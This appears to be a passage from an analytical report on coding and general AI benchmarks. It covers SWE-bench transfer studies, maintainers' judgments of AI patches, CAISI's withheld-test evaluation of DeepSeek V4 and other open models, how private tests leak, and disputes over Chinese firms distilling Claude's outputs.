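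Memorization may also affect the results in both tables. Django's code has been public for years, so the base models may have recalled some of the 359 methods from memory, especially since the first half of a method is a good prompt for recalling the second. Some of the losses could come from forgetting Django's code rather than losing skill.

### The same models with their tools

Six of the seven public models had learned to work through a scaffold by imitating agents' trajectories, so testing them without one could hide much of what they had learned. In an appendix, Shibaev and colleagues repeated the method-generation test inside SWE-agent, the scaffold the two SWE-agent-LM models were built for. The agent had to open the file itself and had ten steps to add the missing method.

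| Model | SWE-agent, 10 steps | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 8.6% | 64.1% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6% | 66.6% |

With the scaffold, the larger trained model beat its base by 31 points. Writing a missing method is a different task from fixing a reported bug, so this gain is transfer, and it weakens the claim that the training helped only on SWE-bench.

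The gain probably doesn't come from better code-writing, though. The smaller base model solved more than half of the tasks from a plain prompt and none through the scaffold, so it lacked the ability to use the scaffold. With 75 steps instead of ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, about what its base model scores with no tools. Nobody ran the base model with 75 steps, so some of the 31-point lead may reflect how quickly each model works.

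A better test would give the models tools and a task that needs them. Xie and colleagues report results for two such tasks: SWT-Bench, in which an agent writes tests that expose a reported bug, and Commit-0, in which it builds a software library. All four models in the table started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The middle two are R2EGym-32B-Agent and SWE-agent-LM-32B from the Django study, listed by their training data.

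| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| R2E-Gym (bug fixes) | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith (bug fixes) | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym (no bug fixes) | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

Bug-fix training raised the SWE-bench score by about 30 points but changed the other two scores by less than five points. One model's success rate at writing tests halved. So the weak transfer that Shibaev and colleagues found isn't due only to removing the tools.

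Xie and colleagues trained the model in the last row on 4,470 trajectories from four exercises: finding a function from its description, finding the code responsible for an issue, finding everything a function calls, and rewriting a deleted function. In the first three, the agent only adds comments to the code. The model never practised fixing a bug, but its SWE-bench score rose by 25 points, more than three-quarters of the gain from SWE-smith. Much of a small model's gain on SWE-bench therefore seems to come from learning to search a project and edit files reliably. After training, the share of attempts in which the model repeated the same action three times in a row fell from 29% to under 2%.

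Smaller experiments by the same team, on 50 easier SWE-bench tasks, support this. When they removed the file edits from the trajectories, so that the student gave its plan in a message instead, most of the benefit disappeared. Practice on LiveCodeBench puzzles didn't help on these tasks, even inside a dummy repository with the same tools. Practice on the 12 projects that SWE-bench uses was no better than practice on others. That last result makes Django a little less favourable as a test than it first seems. If this training teaches models general habits of searching and editing but little about particular projects, then they have few chances to use what they learned in a test that requires no searching or file editing, even if the project is familiar.

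### A larger model trained by reinforcement learning

The models in the Django study have 7 or 32 billion parameters and mostly date from 2024 and 2025. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) got a much better result with Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,000 changes to real projects and 700 command-line tasks, all written by experts. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, but it fell to zero if a change to a project broke anything that had worked before.

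| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (whole systems) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Together, the gains are far larger than chance would produce. Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of attempts at the same tasks from before and after training. The original model usually came close on DeepSWE, and its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put both functions where the instructions said. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to finish and check its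 work more than it had learned new facts about programming.

All six benchmarks test agents, and 700 of the training tasks were in the style of Terminal-Bench, so most of this transfer is to work similar to the training tasks. The least similar benchmark is SWE-Marathon, whose tasks take hours and resemble nothing in the training, but a rise from one task solved to five out of 20 isn't statistically significant by itself. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran each benchmark once. Nobody has tested the trained model on writing or completing code without tools.

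The difference from the Django results could come from the model's size, the variety of the tasks or the training method. DeepSWE-Preview, the only one of the seven public models that its developers trained purely by reinforcement learning, was also the only one that improved on more tasks than it got worse at. This is weak evidence that the method matters, because DeepSWE-Preview also started from a different base model and most of its changes were under a point.

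The advice in the title of the JetBrains paper still holds. A higher SWE-bench score after training on similar tasks isn't enough to show that a model has improved at coding in general, because small models often improve on the benchmark without improving elsewhere. But the evidence doesn't show that this kind of training can't improve other coding work, and the results from Kimi K2.7 Code suggest that it can. The large gaps between models that Shibaev and colleagues accept as real also appear on their Django tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.0% on generation, 76.6% on completion and 78.3% on repair, while the best scores among the three small base models were 67.4%, 60.2% and 47.4%.

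### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

All of these scores depend on automated tests, but a project's maintainers may not want a patch even if it passes every test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

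Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. In a small check beforehand, it had found a good patch among the failures for only one of 27 issues.

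Even with this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They often objected that the code was poorly styled or didn't follow the project's conventions, but some patches broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes half the time.

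| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The general drop is well supported, but the individual figures are rough because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks. Still, GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, and METR separately found its code quality much weaker than the Claude models'. Sonnet 4.5 ranks first of the five by both measures.

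The adjustment for strictness is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the model in METR's example between 42% and 62%. The gap also varied from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, and no Django maintainer took part. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models, but the models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can normally revise a patch after criticism. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

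Newer models still have trouble meeting maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote down what they would require before merging a change. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero. One task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made using the function for the whole warning an essential requirement.

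The latest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A patch that meets the essential requirements can still lose points for style, so these scores aren't the shares of patches that a maintainer would merge. A language model does part of the grading, using the maintainers' criteria. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin.

Evidence from real pull requests is similar but less controlled. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that projects merged 41% of agents' pull requests for fixing slow software and 80% of those from people. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found a much smaller gap on similar work, with 57% merged for agents and 65% for people. A project may also leave a good patch unmerged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes and found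 that timing and workflow affected whether they were merged, as did failed tests and incomplete work.

Merging also doesn't prove that a patch is good. *Merged, Not Measured* found that nine of the 30 merged fixes it measured brought no significant speed-up or made things slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those for human work in the same projects.

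A patch that a maintainer would reject can still save a programmer time if it is easy to correct. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025, when the best models already solved around half of SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models seem to speed developers up, but the size of the effect is hard to measure, partly because some developers no longer wanted to take part or kept some of their work out of the study.

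## DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and withheld tests

Developers can prepare a model for any benchmark they can read. Evaluators can measure how it does without that preparation by using a withheld test, whose tasks developers and the public never see. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them withheld. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best US models, whereas it interpreted DeepSeek's own results as implying a lag of about two months.

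### Nine benchmarks and one rating

The nine benchmarks cover five fields. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, an agent rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond test science, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles. The last three use problems from school mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
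|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (withheld) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (withheld set) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no score |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
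| Overall rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the puzzles. It calculated the overall ratings with item response theory, as Epoch AI does for its index. Unlike Epoch AI, it used results on individual tasks where possible and didn't fit a separate slope for each benchmark. It weighted the five fields equally. The calculation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so the ratings also reflect some tests that aren't in the table.

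Every 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For Opus 4.6 and V4, that gives

3^((999 − 800)/200) ≈ 3

If V4 has a 50% chance on some task (odds of 1 to 1), Opus 4.6 would have a 75% chance (3 to 1). Where V4 has a 20% chance, Opus 4.6 would have about 43%, and where V4 has 90%, it would have 96%. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the true ratio of their odds is probably between 2.4 and 3.7.

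None of the nine benchmarks shows a threefold difference in odds. The largest difference is on ARC-AGI-2, where Opus 4.6's odds are about twice V4's. The differences are smaller than threefold partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on one task and a 10% chance on another, for an average of 50%. Tripling its odds on both tasks raises the chances to 96% and 25%, for an average of 61%. The odds at 61% are only about 1.5 times the odds at 50%.

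The gap between the two models is also very uneven. Opus 4.6 leads by 14 to 17 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The two are nearly level in science, and V4 is slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests, although every model in the table scores at least 90% on those. The hacking puzzles are public, so withheld tests aren't the only ones where V4 falls behind.

### Two months or eight

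CAISI estimates V4's lag in months by comparing it with older US models. V4's rating is similar to the rating of GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 seemed about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months before it.

DeepSeek's written claims are more modest than that. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the model roughly three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning and rates it slightly worse than the best closed models on public agent benchmarks. In the company's internal agent test, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5, from November 2025. On these claims, DeepSeek and CAISI disagree by a few months, less than the contrast between two and eight months suggests.

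Statistical error in V4's rating can't account for much of the disagreement. If GPT-5 also rates about 800, the best US rating rose by some 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, since an evaluator who used only the science and mathematics tests would have found V4 level with Opus 4.6.

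CAISI fixed its suite in advance, so it couldn't have dropped the tests on which V4 did well. Few companies offer this protection when they report their own scores. But CAISI also published a chart that sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside tests on which V4 lags. The chart alone gives a more dramatic impression than the full table supports.

### The drop from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench

V4 is five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench. It is tempting to conclude that DeepSeek trained V4 towards the public test. CAISI's later report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), adds three more models to the comparison:

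| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, scores 32 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, and V4 scores 30 points lower. For a study of costs, CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because no other US model it considered did about as well as V4 on public benchmarks without being much more expensive per token. So if DeepSeek had trained much more heavily for public tests than OpenAI had, V4 should have done clearly worse than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench. But V4 scored three points higher, well within the margin of error.

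DeepSeek may still have trained its model on many SWE-bench-like tasks, as OpenAI may have done with its small model. But the drop alone isn't evidence that DeepSeek did something US companies didn't.

The Claude results also make it harder to treat the size of a model's drop from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench as a measure of benchmaxxing. Opus 4.8 scores eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but no better on PortBench. GPT-5.5 trails Opus 4.8 by six points on SWE-bench Verified but leads it by 17 on PortBench. By that measure, Opus 4.8 would be nearly as bad as V4. A simpler explanation is that porting a whole tool is a different and longer job than fixing one bug, and that weaker models fall further behind on it.

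The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing either. PortBench gives partial credit, and its score is the highest share of hidden test cases that the new version of the tool passed. A score of 60% could come from many ports a little over half finished, or from a mix of perfect ports and useless ones. Subtracting one benchmark's score from the other's therefore compares models only roughly. V4's PortBench score also has a margin of error of more than five points.

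### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for the kinds of faults OpenAI and others found in the public tasks of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. CAISI's two reports don't give the number of tools or name the programming languages. In May CAISI planned to publish a detailed description, but its July report still describes PortBench in two sentences.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page under its new name, says its duties include assessing the models of US "adversaries" and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. In about April 2026, the month of the V4 tests, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help run the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).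 By November its staff were reporting to the White House, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. But its website now lists a draft guide open for comment until February 2027.

None of this shows that anyone adjusted V4's scores. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to rule out a faulty installation. It also reported findings that favour DeepSeek. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

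A second government body, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has tested V4 with its own tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each. In a long simulated attack on a company network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. These results are fairly close to CAISI's estimate, but they cover only hacking, and the two institutes work together.

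The choice of scaffold is harder to defend than the choice of tests. CAISI ran every agent in the same simple ReAct scaffold so that the results would be comparable. It acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and limits on computation. The comparison would still be fair if every model's score dropped by the same amount, but experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues showed that a change of scaffold can lower models' scores by very different amounts. The GPQA Diamond check doesn't address this problem, because it involves answering science questions, not operating tools.

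CAISI's token limits could also affect models differently, because a model that reasons at length will hit them sooner than a concise one, even if both would eventually solve the task. CAISI counts a "weighted" total of all the output, 23% of the unique input and 2% of the total input. The total input grows quickly because an agent's history goes back to the model at every step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 unique ones and has a total input of 20 million would have a weighted total of 715,000 (200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000). That is within the limit of a million for a PortBench task but over the limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

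UK AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

### GLM-5.2 and the Kimi models

Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and rated it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, far below even Opus 4.6.

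To get good results from GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That is more than the differences between most of the leading models on those tests, so an evaluator who didn't use the prompt would have ranked GLM-5.2 too low.

In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, only on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The US models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the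 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

The other test was a 32-step attack on the simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

ExploitBench is public, and Kimi K3 still did far worse on it than the US models. A public benchmark can therefore show a wide gap if it is hard enough and developers haven't targeted it. But the assessment is weak evidence about Kimi K3's general ability. The institutes ran only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall hacking rating on ExploitBench alone. They also didn't name the US models in the average.

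### The gap across 17 benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified and PortBench are only two tests, but researchers have looked for the same pattern in 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They found that in 2026 the best open models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

They mark each benchmark at regular scores, usually every 5%, and measure the time between the first closed model reaching a mark and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several marks in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months for each mark. The analysis used about 110 such measurements. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards.

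The method ignores scores that no open model has reached yet, because nobody knows how long reaching them will take. It therefore measures the age of the closed models that today's open models have caught up with. It doesn't predict how long open models will need to catch up with today's closed models.

Several biases probably make the gap on private tests look too large. Evaluators who want to keep their tasks secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the original. People also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck. US companies have also had more access than others to some of the private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to material from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark.

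The public results have a different weakness. Many of them, including about 70% of the GSM8K scores, come from the developers, who used different settings. If the makers of open models presented their scores more favourably than other developers did, the public gap would look smaller than it is.

The public and private benchmarks also differ in what they test. All three benchmarks classed as "reasoning" are private, and they show the largest gap of any category. Open models might be worse at that kind of reasoning whether or not the tasks are secret. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require public and private versions of the same test, as GSM8K and GSM1k provide for school mathematics.

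*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) gives a commercial explanation for why the gap on public tests might be small. Leading US companies pay large sums for training environments, which are sets of automatically graded tasks, and Chinese companies buy many of them later at a steep discount. If a vendor can build an environment that imitates a popular benchmark, the Chinese companies can keep up on that benchmark. Newer kinds of work, such as accounting or law, are harder to imitate because much of the data is private. Lambert calls it naive, though, to attribute Chinese developers' progress to overfitting alone.

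Experience with the models supports that view. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI researchers were still choosing GLM-5.2 for their own work weeks after its release, partly because it was fast. It also describes some surprise that US companies, with far more resources, hadn't pulled further ahead.

### Ninety-three days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a much smaller figure, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

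The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The other 29 days passed between then and Raschka's calculation, and the figure will grow daily until a better open model appears. In CAISI's evaluation and the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap is dated from the open model's release, so 64 days is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

Even so, two months is much less than CAISI's eight for V4 or six for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a newer model, so the gap may have narrowed. But tests of Kimi itself also give different lags. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts it level with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, a lag of about five months when counted to the publication of Kimi's weights. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from what the tests measure, since an index of general benchmarks and a set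 of long hacking exercises can easily give different results for the same model.

Raschka also measured Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model. It was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap between open and closed models is therefore different from the gap between China and the United States, although CAISI's charts compare countries and most of the best open models are Chinese.

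Developers still report near-equality on the public tests they choose. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the DeepSWE score that beat Opus 5 was also just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 73.0%. The result may well be accurate for that benchmark, but V4's record is a reason to wait for a test that DeepSeek didn't select before extending the claim to other work.

### How withheld tests leak

Evaluators have three main ways to use tasks that a model hasn't seen. Each fails differently.

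| Type of test | Who can see the tasks | How they can reach training data |
|---|---|---|
| Private, such as PortBench | The evaluator, and whoever operates the servers that run the model | Saved copies of the prompts |
| Semi-private, such as the ARC-AGI-2 set | The evaluator and a limited number of outside parties | Saved prompts, or copies that those parties hold |
| Freshly collected, such as problems from a new competition | Everyone, once they are public | Ordinary collection of web pages for the next model |

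A private test isn't entirely private once someone uses it on a commercial model. CAISI downloaded V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek and Z.ai never received the PortBench tasks. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it had to send the instructions and the original tools outside its own systems, though it could keep the hidden test cases there. There is no sign that either company kept the material or trained on it, and an evaluator can get a promise that they won't. But if PortBench did leak this way, later US models would have an advantage and the gap with China would look wider.

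Evaluators can't always avoid the problem by running the model themselves, because closed models can't be downloaded and the largest open ones need expensive hardware. METR and Epoch AI use outside hosts for Chinese models to keep their tasks secret, but they risk testing a slightly degraded version, which could make the scores less accurate.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, needs to test commercial models on the semi-private set, so some outside parties may have seen the puzzles. But many more models have comparable scores on this set than on a test like PortBench, which only CAISI can run. Readers can compare V4's 46% with many other results, though only roughly, because CAISI and the foundation average the tasks differently.

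Freshly collected tests don't need to be secret at first, and outsiders can inspect every task, but the tests don't stay new for long. ExploitBench uses flaws from after 2023, which were new to that year's models but not necessarily to models from 2026. The mathematics sets in CAISI's suite date from 2024 and 2025 and are also public now. Some of the scores above 90% may come partly from memorization.

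These designs, like GSM1k, don't prevent developers from training on similar tasks. A developer who read CAISI's short description of PortBench could collect command-line tools, have a model port them and check the results against each tool's existing tests. Training this way would raise the model's PortBench score even if none of the benchmark's own tasks had leaked.

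## Claude's outputs as training data for rival models

A developer can prepare its model for a test it has never seen by collecting answers from another model that is good at the same kind of work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting answers from its Claude models on a large scale. US officials have since argued that such copying explains much of the Chinese models' progress, and that benchmark scores overstate what the copies can do.

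### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms. MiniMax accounted for about 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, using and coordinating tools |
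| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

Coding and agent benchmarks test most of these skills. When Anthropic released a new model partway through, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

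Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers, including more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. These counts don't directly measure how much training data the companies obtained. Some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's exchanges were requests from their own customers, which the companies had passed on to Claude. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June were for cleaning up text Z.ai had already collected.

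That month the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

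The advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so its answers could only have gone into later versions of V3.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The practice is common. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as distilled in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and quotes Elon Musk admitting in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate, but objects to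 its covert, unauthorised use.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

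### What a strong model can still learn

Moonshot and DeepSeek already had strong models, so they had less to gain from ordinary questions and answers than the small student models in earlier experiments. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects that the benefit is very uneven and can be large for a skill that a company has no training process for yet. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at working through long agent tasks, so its trajectories, the step-by-step records of those tasks, were worth copying. Its mathematics outputs were less useful because many other models could already provide good training data for that skill.

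Lambert also made a rough estimate of how much data the February figures represent. Anthropic had counted exchanges, not tokens, so the first step was to assume a length of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax had about 16.4 million exchanges between them, which gives

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

or, in Lambert's rounded version, 150 to 400 billion. For comparison, the dataset of worked answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. The two companies' haul was therefore big enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens on the same assumption. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on V4.

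The total depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. If the average were only 2,000 tokens, the total for Moonshot and MiniMax would be 33 billion, not much more than Olmo 3's set. Including the agents' input would count the same text many times.

Lambert then argues that the volume of data is a crude measure of its value. Researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student model worse, and choosing which outputs to use and how to mix them with other data is itself a research problem. A small, well-chosen set can also be useful. The Reuters story describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

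Copied answers can't replace reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts, and the best models now depend on large amounts of it. A company with billions of tokens from Claude still needs the chips and software for this stage. Lambert judges from the Chinese companies' published research that their software for it is excellent. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that copied answers don't reveal a model's architecture either. DeepSeek's own engineers, for example, had to develop its designs for processing long inputs more efficiently.

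Lambert concludes that distillation helps but is not crucial to what these companies achieve in late-stage training. The argument about reinforcement learning is a little weaker than it looks, however, because Claude can write the tasks and grade the results even though it can't make the student's attempts. Anthropic says some of the collected material may be used to create tens of thousands of such tasks, and DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that those grades were used in a live training run, but by September Anthropic was reporting that Z.ai had used Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and judge other models' outputs.

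The September figures also imply far more data than the February estimate. At Lambert's assumed length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times the Olmo 3 set. That is probably far more than anyone would use as worked answers, so either the exchanges were much shorter or many were used for other purposes. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure.

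### GLM 5.1 against its alleged teacher

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, sent government departments a memo about distillation. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also argued that these models' abilities may not last as companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation. Testing today's models can't settle that second argument, because it is about the future supply of data.

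If Kratsios is right, a distilled model should score close to its teacher on public benchmarks but fall behind on tasks that nobody could have prepared for. CAISI's results fit this pattern, with scores dropping from public to withheld tests, but the withheld tasks are also harder, and weaker models may simply struggle more with them.

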